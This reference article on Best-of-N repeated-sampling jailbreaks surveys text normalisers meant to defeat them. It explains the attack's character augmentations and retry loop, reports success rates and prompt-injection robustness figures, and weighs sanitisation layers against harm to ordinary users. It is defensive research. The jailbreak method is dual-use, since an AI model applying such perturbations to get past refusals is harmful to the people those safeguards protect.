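# Input sanitisation against repeated-sampling jailbreaks

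## Repeated-sampling jailbreaks and the idea of sanitising input

In a repeated-sampling jailbreak, an attacker sends a language model many randomly altered copies of one request until one gets an answthat the developer wanted the model to withhold. Input sanitisation is a defence that rewrites every prompt by a fixed rule before it reaches the model. If the rule turns many altered copies into the same text, an attacker who sends a thousand prompts may be making far fewer than a thousand different attempts.

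### Refusals, jailbreaks and the value of a second try

Developers train a chat model in stages. In the first, the model learns most of its knowledge, including dangerous knowledge, from a very large body of text. Later stages use worked examples and ratings of answers to shape its behaviour. They include safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for working malware. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. Jailbreaks are possible because safety training usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place. It makes a harmful answer unlikely, but whether the model gives one still depends on the wording and spelling of the request and partly on chance.

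Luck plays a part because a language model normally picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random, weighted by the probability it gives every possible token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The model always takes the most likely token at temperature 0 and draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities at temperature 1. An attacker doesn't have to turn this randomness on. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has a default temperature of 0.8. The model can therefore refuse a question on one try and answer it on the next.

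Published safety figures usually average over the randomness in a model's responses. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the share of clearly harmful prompts that drew a harmless response. This was 94.67% without a system prompt and without the extra safeguards that the company runs in production, and 99.53% with the claude.ai system prompt. These figures describe what happens to a typical prompt, but an attacker who can retry needs only one of N tries to succeed.

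The per-attempt success rate is the share of single attempts that draw a harmful answer. Coverage, which many papers call the attack success rate at N, is the share of harmful requests that the attacker gets answered at least once within N attempts. If every attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 1% for every request, expected coverage after 100 attempts is about 63%. But a published average of 1% could also mean that one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, in which case coverage stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes.

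### The Best-of-N attack

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, turned retrying into a systematic method. The attacker needs only to send prompts and read answers, with no access to the model's weights or its token probabilities. The attack is a loop:

1. Alter the request at random.
2. Send the altered prompt to the target model, the model under attack.
3. Have a second model grade the answer for harm.
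4. Stop if the answer is harmful. Otherwise go back to the original request and alter it afresh, up to N times.

The alterations, called augmentations, are random changes that leave the meaning recognisable. The three used for text all work on single characters. The team chose their probabilities by checking that people could still read a request after all three had been applied. The table shows them applied in turn to a harmless sentence.

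| Augmentation | Probability | The sentence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Please explain how bread dough rises in a warm kitchen |
| Shuffle the inner letters of words longer than three characters | 0.6 | Paelse explain how baerd dough rsies in a warm kcithen |
| Capitalise characters at random | 0.6 | PAElSe ExPLaiN HoW BaERd dOUgH rSIeS iN A WaRM kCItHEn |
| Shift a character by one ASCII code | 0.06 | PAElSe ExPKaiN HoW BaERd dOUhH rSIeS iM A WaRM kCItHEn |

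ASCII is the standard numbering of English letters, digits and punctuation, in which g is 103 and h is 104. In the last row, an L has become a K, a g has become an h and an N has become an M. This change has a tenth of the probability of the others because a few more such shifts would make the sentence very hard to read.

Hughes and colleagues took their test requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that comes with a prompt for grading the answers. They used 159 direct requests from its standard test set, leaving out those about copyright and those that need accompanying context, and allowed up to 10,000 attempts on each at temperature 1. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers then read every answer it flagged. They counted an answer as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete. This standard is generous, although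 they describe most of the successes as comprehensive.

With N = 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of the requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single attempt in plain spelling had worked for 0.6% of them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A hundred attempts were enough to reach 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, where they cost about $9. (The figures for smaller N are averages over many simulated attacks, resampled from the record of the long runs.) The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests on a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. In the abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Hughes and colleagues report that the attack also defeats reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. The attack works on images and speech too, with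 different augmentations for each.

Two of the paper's follow-up experiments matter for any defence that rewrites prompts. The first repeated the attack at temperature 0, which nearly eliminates randomness in the target model's output. For text, the drop in success ranged from 0.7% for Claude 3 Opus to 27.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Changes to the prompt were therefore enough to preserve most of the attack's success, while repeatedly sending the unaltered request was much less effective. The second experiment looked for patterns that distinguished successful prompts from failed ones and found no significant relationship between the augmentations and the content of the requests. No particular misspelling seems to be responsible. Hughes and colleagues attribute the attack's strength to the variance it adds to the input, which suggests that removing this variance might help a defender a lot, while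 a list of bad variants would help little.

How coverage grows with N is less settled. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve −log(coverage) = aN^(−b), in which a sets the starting level and b the rate of improvement. They forecast text results at 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. If the curve holds, coverage approaches 100% as N grows, and they cautiously suggest that the attack might eventually succeed on any request. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which models the attack with tools from physics, finds no fixed power law. It also reports that the late part of the curve depends on the hardest prompts in the test set, so an extrapolation may reflect the benchmark as much as the model.

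### Repeated attempts on current models

All of those headline results concern models from 2024, and they are history. Later measurements of the attack exist mainly for small and medium-sized models with downloadable weights. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, reproduced the original character changes on three of them, with 100 HarmBench requests, 100 attempts at each and no defence in place:

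| Target model | Per-attempt success rate | Coverage at N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.3% | 62% |

In the Gemma row, an average success rate of only 4.3% per attempt still leads to a breach on most requests when sampling is repeated. If every request had carried that same chance, coverage would have been about 99%, so many requests must have been far harder to breach than the average implies.

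Frontier models are harder to study from outside. *Escaping Alignment* went no further than open-weight models of intermediate size because testing proprietary ones would have exceeded the available computing power and broken the providers' terms of service. The providers' own published results on repeated attempts mostly concern other attacks. The clearest figures in Anthropic's card are for prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read during a task, such as an email. The security company Gray Swan selected 1,804 such attacks from public competitions because they transferred well between models. It then ran them and estimated the chance that an attacker succeeds within k attempts.

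| Model | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among the other developers' models in the comparison, the most robust reached 9.2% at fifteen attempts, and most fell between 24% and 53%. The Claude models' rates are low, but each rises at least tenfold between the first attempt and the fifteenth. In another of the card's tests, an automated attacker could call the model 400 times, was told when a safeguard had blocked it, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something new. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Gray Swan's own automated attacker tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions in chat. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

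These attackers are stronger than a random scrambler because they choose what to try next, but they are limited by making far fewer attempts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, has the same limit. It tested four families of automated jailbreak on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with hundreds of thousands of attempts spread over 7,826 harmful requests, an average of fewer than 130 per request for the three models together. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra finds that model safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult requests from real use and from human red-teaming, but this comparison does not show how many tries an attacker would need.

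No one appears to have published a coverage figure for Best-of-N, at hundreds or thousands of attempts per request, on any current frontier model. That includes Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on November 9. The 2024 percentages are probably a poor guide to these systems, but the mechanism behind them, a small chance of failure repeated over many tries, is not specific to 2024 models.

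### Rewriting the prompt first

If an attack relies on varying the prompt, the obvious defence is to remove the variation. A normaliser does this by rewriting each prompt according to a fixed rule, so that the same input always gives the same output, called the normal form. For example, a normaliser that only converted text to lower case would turn both "PLeaSE exPLain" and "pleASE EXplaIN" into "please explain", so an attacker who sent both would give the model the same text twice.

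Defenders already use rules of this sort for related problems. One sanitiser in *Antares-Smaug* (2026) removes zero-width spaces, replaces Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, collapses a word repeated three times in a row, and deletes any sentence that matches a list of suspicious phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. The first two steps merge different spellings of the same text. The deletion step has to recognise an attack, so it depends on which attacks its designer anticipated. None of the paper's three pre-processing defences lowered the success of two attack families that the paper calls floods.

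Rewriting is one of several places at which a defender can intervene. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts defences by stage, from training through to checks on the finished answer, and keeps input modification, which changes the prompt, separate from the input guard, which screens the prompt and may block it. A sanitising system can use both. A guard in this position is a gate, a classifier that either blocks a prompt or passes it on, and the prompt then travels as follows:

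augmented prompt → normaliser → gate (optional) → target model → answer

Normalisation must come first, so that both the gate and the target model read the normal form. If the target model still received the original text, it would face all the variation that the normaliser had removed. Zhang and colleagues built two versions of this pipeline. In both, the normaliser converts variant forms of a character to a standard one under a Unicode rule called NFKC, ignores capitalisation, and reduces runs of blank space. In the simpler version, the target model then answers. In the other, a ready-made classifier, WildGuard or LlamaGuard-3-8B, first screens the normalised prompt, and the researchers regard this as the strongest form that a defender would build against Best-of-N. Neither version needs retraining or access to the model's weights, which makes input-side defences practical for a company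 that hosts someone else's model.

With a gate in place, an attempt also has to get past both the gate and the target model. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) tests a guardrail with 30 malicious texts, each in many variants that combine the Best-of-N character changes with others, such as look-alike letters and invisible characters. It counts an attack as successful if the guardrail allows even one variant through. In a full pipeline, that attack could still fail, because the target model may refuse what the gate has passed.

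Whether any of this stops a repeat attacker depends on where the differences between attempts come from. Zhang and colleagues learned this from a fault in their own experiment. For each request, they sent a target model the same fixed prompt a hundred times, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed, and recorded the results as a hundred attempts. The responses were genuine, but they amounted to one attempt repeated a hundred times. They concluded that repeated attempts differ only if the prompt varies or if there is randomness in the target model or the defence. A normaliser acts on the prompt, so it does not affect the target model's random sampling at temperature 1. It also leaves alone any change that its rule does not cover, from a shuffled word to a complete rewording. The effectiveness of input sanitisation therefore depends on which sources of variation the rewriting removes and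 how much an attacker can still do with the rest.

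## How a text normaliser merges prompts, and what it costs ordinary users

A normaliser is a function c that takes any text x and returns its normal form c(x). It groups prompts into classes, with two prompts x and y in the same class when c(x) = c(y). For example, a normaliser that only converts letters to lower case puts "Bread" and "BREAD" in one class and the scrambled "baerd" in another.

Merging prompts limits an attacker, but it also makes the chatbot less useful to ordinary users, because it removes any difference between two prompts in the same class before the model can use it. The function c(x) = x merges nothing, so it has no effect on either group. A function that turned every prompt into the word "hello" would leave the attacker with a single prompt but make the chatbot useless. Practical normalisers fall between these extremes, and most apply several simple rules, or layers,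 one after another.

### Repeatability, idempotence and order

A normaliser should be repeatable, always giving the same output for the same input. It should also be idempotent, meaning that a second application changes nothing: c(c(x)) = c(x). In a system with several components, one program may normalise text that another has already normalised. If the second pass changes the text again, a gate and a target model could receive different prompts.

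The music service Spotify ran into this problem with usernames. A function reduced each name to a canonical form, so that "BigBird" and "bigbird" could not be separate accounts. In the company's example, an attacker who wants the account "bigbird" registers the name in small raised capitals, ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ. The function turns this into "BIGBIRD", which does not clash with any existing account. When the attacker requests a password reset, the function again produces "BIGBIRD", and the reset link goes to the attacker's email address. Using the link runs the function on "BIGBIRD", which gives "bigbird", so the new password is set on the victim's account.

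The function's specification guaranteed idempotence only for characters in an old version of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. A check that rejected newer characters had stopped working in version 2.5 of the programming language Python. Spotify fixed this by running the function again on its own output and rejecting any name for which the two results differed.

Another remedy is to repeat a rule until the text stops changing. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends this for removing invisible characters in programs written in Java. Java stores some characters as two halves. If an invisible character sits between two stray halves, deleting it joins them, and they can form a new invisible character that a single pass would miss. The repetition always ends if the rule only deletes, because every change shortens the text, but it may never end if the rule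 replaces words. For example, a rule that swapped "form" and "from" would keep changing any text that contained either word.

The order of the layers matters too. If a normaliser converts letters to lower case and then applies NFKC, the Unicode rule for variant characters, the raised capitals become "BIGBIRD". They have no lower-case versions, so the first step leaves them unchanged and the second turns them into ordinary capitals. In the opposite order, the result is "bigbird". A layer that sorts letters also has to come after the conversion to lower case, because computers usually sort capitals ahead of small letters. Otherwise, the inner letters of "bREad" would sort to "ERa" and those of "brEAd" to "AEr", and the normaliser would not merge the two spellings.

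### Layers for characters, case and spaces

NFKC merges characters that differ in form but usually not in meaning, such as the full-width "Ａ" and the ordinary "A", an example from UnicodeFYI's *Unicode Security*. A narrower rule, canonical equivalence, merges only different encodings of the same character, such as an é stored as one unit or as an e followed by an accent. *Let's talk about usernames*, a guide for web developers, recommends NFKC and warns that the two rules give different results for many strings.

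NFKC does not merge letters that only look alike. A Cyrillic "а" remains distinct from a Latin "a", so to merge them a defender needs a separate table of look-alikes. NFKC can damage ordinary text. It treats a raised digit as a variant of the plain one, so "10²" becomes "102", and it turns "1½ cups of flour" into "11⁄2 cups of flour".

A further layer deletes invisible characters, such as the zero-width space. NFKC leaves that character in place, so two prompts can look identical and still be different strings. But deleting every invisible character damages some users' text. Persian spelling relies on the zero-width non-joiner to keep neighbouring letters from connecting. Many emoji are sequences of simpler ones linked by invisible joiners, and deleting the joiners turns a family emoji into a row of separate people.

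Case folding converts all letters to the same case, which undoes the random capitalisation in Best-of-N. The sentence "Please explain how bread dough rises in a warm kitchen" has 45 letters, so it can be capitalised in about 35 trillion ways, and case folding turns them all into the same text.

The correct case conversion depends on the language. In Turkish, the lowercase of "I" is a dotless "ı", according to UnicodeFYI. According to *Let's talk about usernames*, whether a system treats "Straßburg" and "Strassburg" as the same word often depends on whether it converts to lower or upper case. Case can also change meaning in English, where "Co" is cobalt and "CO" is carbon monoxide. Programming languages often distinguish names by their capitals. Python, for example, accepts "True" as a value but not "true". If a programmer asks how "String" differs from "string" in C#, case folding makes the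 two words identical.

Whitespace collapse replaces each run of tabs, line breaks and spaces of any kind with one ordinary space. This merges prompts that differ only in their spacing. It cannot rejoin a word that a space has split in two, and it destroys any layout that carries meaning. In Python, for example, indentation determines which lines belong to a loop, so a program put on one line may become ambiguous.

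Zhang and colleagues found that NFKC, case folding and whitespace collapse together merged none of the Best-of-N variants in their tests. Case folding removes the differences in capitals, but the variants still differ in their scrambled and replaced letters. Merging them requires layers that work on letters and words.

### Scrambled words

People can read scrambled words fairly easily if the first and last letters stay in place. *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues, 2016) cites an eye-tracking experiment in which readers' eyes rested on one spot for an average of 236 milliseconds with normal text, 244 with scrambled inner letters and 259 with scrambled word beginnings. The paper's word recogniser uses the same principle, representing each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between, regardless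 of order.

A normaliser can give each word a key made of its first letter, its inner letters in alphabetical order, and its last letter. Every scrambled version of "kitchen" that keeps the k and the n in place has the key "kcehitn". The table shows what happens to a copy of the bread sentence that has gone through all three Best-of-N changes.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Altered prompt | PAElSe ExPKaiN HoW BaERd dOUhH rSIeS iM A WaRM kCItHEn |
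| After case folding | paelse expkain how baerd douhh rsies im a warm kcithen |
| After sorting the inner letters | paelse eaikpxn how baerd dhouh reiss im a warm kcehitn |
| Original sentence after the same two steps | paelse eailpxn how baerd dgouh reiss in a warm kcehitn |

Sorting undoes the scrambling completely, and seven of the ten words now match the original. In each of the other three, the attack had replaced a letter with its neighbour in the ASCII table. The key cannot match a word to its original if a letter is replaced, missing or extra.

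A chat model needs readable text, so the normaliser must turn each key back into a word, and some keys match several words. "Bread", "beard" and "bared" all have the key "baerd". The recogniser that Sakaguchi and colleagues built uses a small neural network to choose between such words. The network reads the representations in sequence and predicts a word for each from a vocabulary of 10,000, so the surrounding words can help it choose.

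The researchers trained and tested the network on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, after damaging every word of four or more letters. It recovered 98.96% of words with scrambled inner letters, against 57.15% for Enchant, a widely used spelling checker. With an inner letter missing, the figures were 85.74% and 37.01%. Deletion is harder because it destroys information. For example, "mss" could be "mess", "mass" or "miss". A much smaller network of about 2 MB still recovered 98.48% of scrambled words, so this layer would add little to the cost of running a chat service.

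Apart from losing capitals, the network mostly confused words with the same key, such as "form" and "from", "there" and "three", or "trail" and "trial". When the key no longer fixed the last letter, the network also confused "quiet" with "quite" and "being" with "begin". When the key fixed no letters, it confused "center" with "recent", and accuracy fell to 96.79%.

The error rate of about 1% applies to innocent prompts as well. A correctly spelled word has the same key as its scrambled versions, so the network receives the same input and makes the same mistakes. A long, perfectly typed question could therefore reach the model with a wrong word in it. A defender could avoid this by leaving dictionary words unchanged. That would protect "form" and "from", but an attacker could then scramble "bread" into "beard" or "bared", and the normaliser would let all three through as different texts.

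### Spelling correction and rewriting by a model

Replaced letters call for a spelling corrector. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, a study of robots that act on written commands, define a simple one exactly. The distance between two words is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. For a word x outside its vocabulary, the corrector looks for the nearest word inside it. It makes the change only if one word is nearer than all others and the distance is no greater than

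r(x) = min{2, max{1, ⌈0.25|x|⌉}}

where |x| is the number of letters and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Words of up to four letters can therefore change by one letter, and longer words by two. If two candidates tie, the word stays as it is.

With an ordinary English dictionary, this rule would correct "expkain" and "douhh", each one letter away from the right word. It would not change "im", because "in", "is" and "it" are equally close. It would turn "baerd" into "bard", which is one deletion away, rather than "bread", which is two changes away. The rule handles scrambled words especially badly because this measure counts swapping two letters as two changes. Matching words by key first and then correcting the rest would help, but both steps would miss some words that are scrambled and also have a wrong letter. For example, "elaqxin" does not have the key of "explain" and is four changes away from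 it.

Learned correctors can do better because they take context into account. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, extended the semi-character recogniser and placed it in front of a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. The classifier, based on the language model BERT, labelled 90.3% of the reviews correctly. When an attacker could make the most damaging one-character change to each review, accuracy fell to 45.8%. The best recogniser raised it to 75.0%.

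The researchers compared three ways of treating a word the recogniser cannot identify: passing it on unchanged, running a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or substituting a neutral word such as "a".

| Treatment of unknown words | Words recognised wrongly | Sensitivity | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% |
| Ask a second recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% |
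| Substitute a neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% |

Sensitivity is the number of distinct texts the recogniser produces divided by the number of altered copies it receives. If the copies all differ, it equals one minus the collapse rate. The second recogniser makes the fewest mistakes, but the neutral word protects the classifier best, because it leaves the attacker with the fewest distinct inputs to try. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that sensitivity generally mattered more than the error rate, which was reasonably low for all three.

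Replacing unfamiliar words with "a" may be tolerable when telling praise from criticism, but it would ruin a question about a rare disease. Even on the fairly simple task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, this replacement lowered BERT's accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% with no attack, because the recogniser altered correctly spelled names. Passing unknown words on unchanged kept accuracy at 89.0%.

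The most flexible layer is a second language model that rewrites every prompt in plain, standard wording. It can use the whole sentence to decide between "bread" and "beard". It may also merge paraphrases, which letter-based rules cannot do, but merging is not guaranteed. Two copies that differ by one letter may come out in different words, and a second rewriting may change the text again. Setting the temperature to zero does not make the rewriter fully repeatable either. Zhang and colleagues found that responses at temperature zero still varied slightly because the server processed requests in batches.

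Rewriting may also lower the quality of answers to harmless questions. In *AutoJailbreak*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by having a language model first decide whether a prompt is benign. Benign prompts go straight to the target model, and only the others go through steps such as spelling correction or summarising. This spares ordinary users but makes the defence depend on that first decision. An attacker can submit many altered copies of a prompt, and any copy judged benign skips the rewriting.

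### Robust Encodings: stability against fidelity

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, treated the size of the classes as an optimisation problem. They began with 100,000 frequent English words. They assumed an attacker who can alter every word of a sentence by inserting, deleting or replacing one letter, or by swapping two neighbouring letters, as long as the word's first and last letters stay the same. Under these rules, the four words "the movie was miserable" have 431,842,320 variants.

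The method groups words into clusters and replaces each word with a code for its cluster. A typo can turn both "at" and "aunt" into "aut", so "aut" is ambiguous. If the two words share a cluster, the ambiguity doesn't matter, because the code is the same either way. If they are in different clusters, the method gives "aut" the code of the more frequent word. An attacker can then change the code of the less frequent word by misspelling it as "aut".

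An encoding has high stability if a word and all its misspellings map to very few codes. It has high fidelity if different words keep different codes, so that a model can still do its job. These aims conflict. If every word had the same code, stability would be perfect, but a model couldn't tell words apart. Giving every spelling its own code would keep words distinct, but each misspelling would then produce a new code.

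Jones and colleagues wrote both aims as formulas. Let ρ(w) be the frequency of the word w, and B(w) the set of codes that w and its typos can produce. Then, summing over all words,

stability = −Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|

This is highest when every word can produce only one code. For fidelity, each word is a vector v(w) with a single 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. Each cluster has an average vector μ, in which frequent words weigh more:

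fidelity = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

where μ(w) is the average for the cluster that contains w. For a cluster of two words with frequencies a and b, the loss works out at 2ab/(a + b). Merging a word that makes up 1% of all text with one that makes up 0.01% costs about 0.0002. Merging two words of 1% each costs 0.01, about fifty times as much. The formula therefore favours attaching rare words to common ones, at the expense of whoever needs the rare word.

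The team built two versions. The first maximises stability by putting any two words that share a typo into the same cluster. This also groups words that share no typo with each other, such as "at" and "about", because each shares one with the rare word "abet". The second version gives fidelity a weight of 0.3 and stability 0.7. It starts with every word in its own cluster, then repeatedly makes the merger that most improves the combined score until no merger would improve it.

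The table gives average accuracy over six language tasks, such as judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The typo corrector is the neutral-word recogniser that Pruthi and colleagues developed.

| System | Accuracy without typos | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT with typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with the most stable clusters | 72.7% | 70.0% |
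| BERT with the compromise clusters | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The real gap between the typo corrector and the clusters is probably larger than 36 points. The figures under attack for the first two systems come from a limited search for damaging typos, so a more thorough attacker could push them lower. The figures for the clusters are exact worst cases, known as robust accuracy, because most of the sentences had fewer than nine possible encodings and a program could try them all. In the film reviews, 66% of the texts had only one encoding, whatever typos the attacker chose.

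An appendix to the same paper tests clusters based on the inner-letter key. Scrambling a word's inner letters cannot move it out of its cluster, so accuracy is 81.4% with or without an attack. Unprotected BERT scores 86.2% without an attack and 15.7% under one. The clusters therefore lower accuracy on unattacked text by an average of 4.8 points, though the drop varies widely between tasks. Accuracy on film reviews fell by only 0.6 points, but on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 71.1% to 61.4%.

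These results do not transfer directly to chat models, because Jones and colleagues trained each classifier on encoded text. If "at" and "abet" share a code, the classifier learns during training to treat that code mostly as "at". The code could be any symbol. The team used the most frequent word in each cluster only to make use of what BERT had already learned from ordinary English. A chat model without this training would treat a question about the word "abet" as a question about "at".

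A developer could fine-tune a chat model on encoded prompts, but the model would still have to answer questions without seeing the word they depend on. A film review usually contains several clues to its verdict, whereas one wrong word can change a question's meaning. The method looks better suited to a gate, because a gate is a classifier and could learn from encoded text.

Another option is to use context to decode each cluster into the right word. A perfect typo corrector would do this, and Jones and colleagues accept that it would have higher fidelity than their clusters with no loss of stability. Existing correctors, however, are far from perfect. When the choice of one word depends on its neighbours, a typo in one place can change the output in another, and it is much harder to list every text an attacker could produce.

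### What ordinary users lose

Puthumanaillam and colleagues compared how several layers affect robots' success on ordinary commands. The robots run on models that turn a written command and camera images into movements. In the attack, a small misspelling, such as "staove" for "stove", makes the robot put a bowl on a plate instead of the stove. The researchers placed each layer in front of one such model, π0.5, and let the attacker search for new misspellings with the layer in place. The middle column of the table compares the robot's success on unaltered commands with its success when there was no layer.

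| Layer | Success kept on unaltered commands | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 95.1% |
| NFKC | 99.7% | 92.4% |
| Whitespace collapse | 99.4% | 83.7% |
| Punctuation stripping | 98.6% | 58.3% |
| Spelling correction | 96.9% | 31.8% |
| Nearest-command matching | 94.2% | 7.4% |

Nearest-command matching replaces the user's input with the most similar entry in a fixed list of approved commands. Half of the similarity score comes from shared words and half from the distance between spellings. In this comparison, every gain in protection further reduced ordinary function. The attack percentages are weak evidence about Best-of-N, because this attacker was searching for a particular wrong action and could add punctuation and spaces. The damage to valid commands, however, does not depend on the attack.

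The study gives an example of the damage each of the three strongest layers can do. Punctuation stripping turns "drawer-2" into "drawer2", which may no longer identify the right drawer. Spelling correction turns "put the pan on the tray" into "put the pen on the tray" if its vocabulary contains "pen" but not "pan". Nearest-command matching can turn "move the mug next to the plate" into "put the mug on the plate" if the list has no command for placing things side by side. In the last two cases the robot receives a clear instruction to do the wrong thing, and nothing in the new text shows that it has changed.

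These were short commands about a few objects in a known scene. A chat service handles almost any subject, so the same layers would probably do more harm there. Nearest-command matching cannot be used, because nobody can list the questions in advance. The inner-letter key would merge "causal" with "casual" and "martial" with "marital", which matters to a student of statistics or military law. A corrector whose vocabulary lacks the surname "Smyth" would probably change it to "Smith". If a user asked whether "recieve" or "receive" is correct, the prompt would reach the model with "receive" in both places.

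Speakers of other languages face a more basic problem because a normaliser built around an English dictionary can't handle their words well. The scheme of Jones and colleagues replaces every word that is neither in its vocabulary nor a typo of a word in it with the same blank marker, so a prompt in Finnish could reach the model as little more than a row of blanks. Chinese and Japanese normally put no spaces between words, so a rule based on the first and last letters of each word can't be applied to them.

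Exemptions can limit the damage to ordinary users. A service could leave program code untouched, or skip spelling correction for prompts in languages its dictionary does not cover. But an attacker can use the same exemptions by writing a request as a comment in a program or translating it into an exempt language. Altered copies of the request would then remain distinct wherever the exemption applied.

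## How many distinct prompts remain after normalisation

If a normaliser undoes most of an attack's random changes but misses one kind, the attacker may still have almost as many different prompts as before. The number left over follows from basic probability, because Hughes and colleagues published how often Best-of-N makes each change. A short, harmless request is enough to show the calculation:

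*please describe how bread dough rises overnight*

The sentence has 47 characters, made up of 41 letters and six spaces. All figures about it in this section, including those in the tables, are this reference's own calculations, not published results. A draw is one randomly altered copy of the sentence. The calculations use the Best-of-N probabilities of 0.6 for a capital, 0.6 for a shuffle and 0.06 for ASCII noise. They also assume that a shuffle makes every order of a word's inner letters equally likely, that noise can change spaces as well as letters, and that noise raises and lowers ASCII codes equally often.

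Hughes and colleagues do not say whether the shuffling probability applies to whole words or single letters. StrongREJECT, a public toolkit for testing jailbreaks, applies it to whole words in its version of the attack, and the calculation does the same.

### Possible texts and likely texts

Each of the 41 letters can be a capital or a small letter, which gives 2^41, or about 2.2 trillion, versions of the sentence. Shuffling the inner letters of each word gives 24 possible orders for "please", 720 for "describe", 5,040 for "overnight", and six each for "bread", "dough" and "rises". "How" is too short to shuffle. Multiplying these numbers gives about 19 billion versions. The ASCII noise can leave each of the 47 characters unchanged or raise or lower its code, which gives 3^47, or about 2.7 × 10^22, versions.

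These totals greatly overstate the variety an attacker gets, because some texts come up far more often than others. Each text adds one to the total, whether it appears once in twenty draws or once in trillions.

A better measure is the effective number of forms, which is one divided by the chance that two random draws give the same text. If text i has probability p_i, then

effective number of forms = 1 / Σ p_i²

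The effective number is a thousand when a thousand texts are equally likely, and lower when some are more likely. Ecologists use the same measure to count the species in a habitat where a few dominate, and political scientists use it to count the parties in a parliament.

Take a word whose inner letters have m possible orders. The attack leaves the word alone 40% of the time, and a shuffle sometimes happens to restore the original order, so the original spelling has probability 0.4 + 0.6/m. Every other spelling has probability 0.6/m. The chance that two draws agree on the word is therefore

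(0.4 + 0.6/m)² + (m − 1)(0.6/m)² = 0.16 + 0.84/m

| Word | Possible orders | Chance that two draws agree | Effective number of forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| bread, dough or rises | 6 | 30.0% | 3.3 |
| please | 24 | 19.5% | 5.1 |
| describe | 720 | 16.1% | 6.2 |
| overnight | 5,040 | 16.0% | 6.2 |

"Overnight" has 840 times as many letter orders as "bread" but less than twice as many effective forms. Two draws both leave a word alone with probability 0.16, so the chance that they agree can't be lower than that. No word, however long, can therefore have more than 6.25 effective forms.

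Two draws of the whole sentence match only if all six words match. Multiplying the six words' chances of matching gives about 0.000136, so shuffling alone produces about 7,400 effective forms, compared with 19 billion possible ones.

A run of 100 draws contains 4,950 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is 4,950 divided by the effective number of forms. For shuffling, the expected number is 0.67, so a run will often contain a repeat. If all 19 billion orders were equally likely, there would be one matching pair in about four million runs.

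Random capitalisation loses much less variety. Two draws agree on a letter's case with probability 0.52, because both make it a capital with probability 0.36 and neither does with probability 0.16. Over 41 letters, this gives about 440 billion effective forms, a fifth of the possible number. A defender who didn't normalise capitals would almost never see the same prompt twice.

### Removing one kind of change at a time

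The next table shows how many distinct prompts remain as a normaliser removes more kinds of change. The expected number of distinct forms is the sum over all texts of 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that a text with probability p on each draw appears at least once in N draws.

| Changes that the normaliser undoes | Effective number of forms | Distinct forms in 100 draws | Distinct forms in 10,000 draws |
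|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 10^18 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Capitals | 2.2 million | 100 | 9,990 |
| Capitals and ASCII noise | 7,400 | 99 | 9,190 |
| Capitals and letter order | 305 | 94 | 7,330 |
| Capitals, letter order and 95% of the noise | 1.3 | 13 | 183 |

Case folding reduces the effective number by a factor of more than 400 billion, but this makes no practical difference to an attacker who sends 100 prompts. 2.2 million effective forms remain, so all 100 draws will differ in 99.8% of runs. A normaliser has to bring the effective number below 4,950 to cause even one expected repeat in 100 draws. For 10,000 draws, the threshold is about 50 million, so case folding does cause a few repeats, but it removes only about 10 of the 10,000 prompts.

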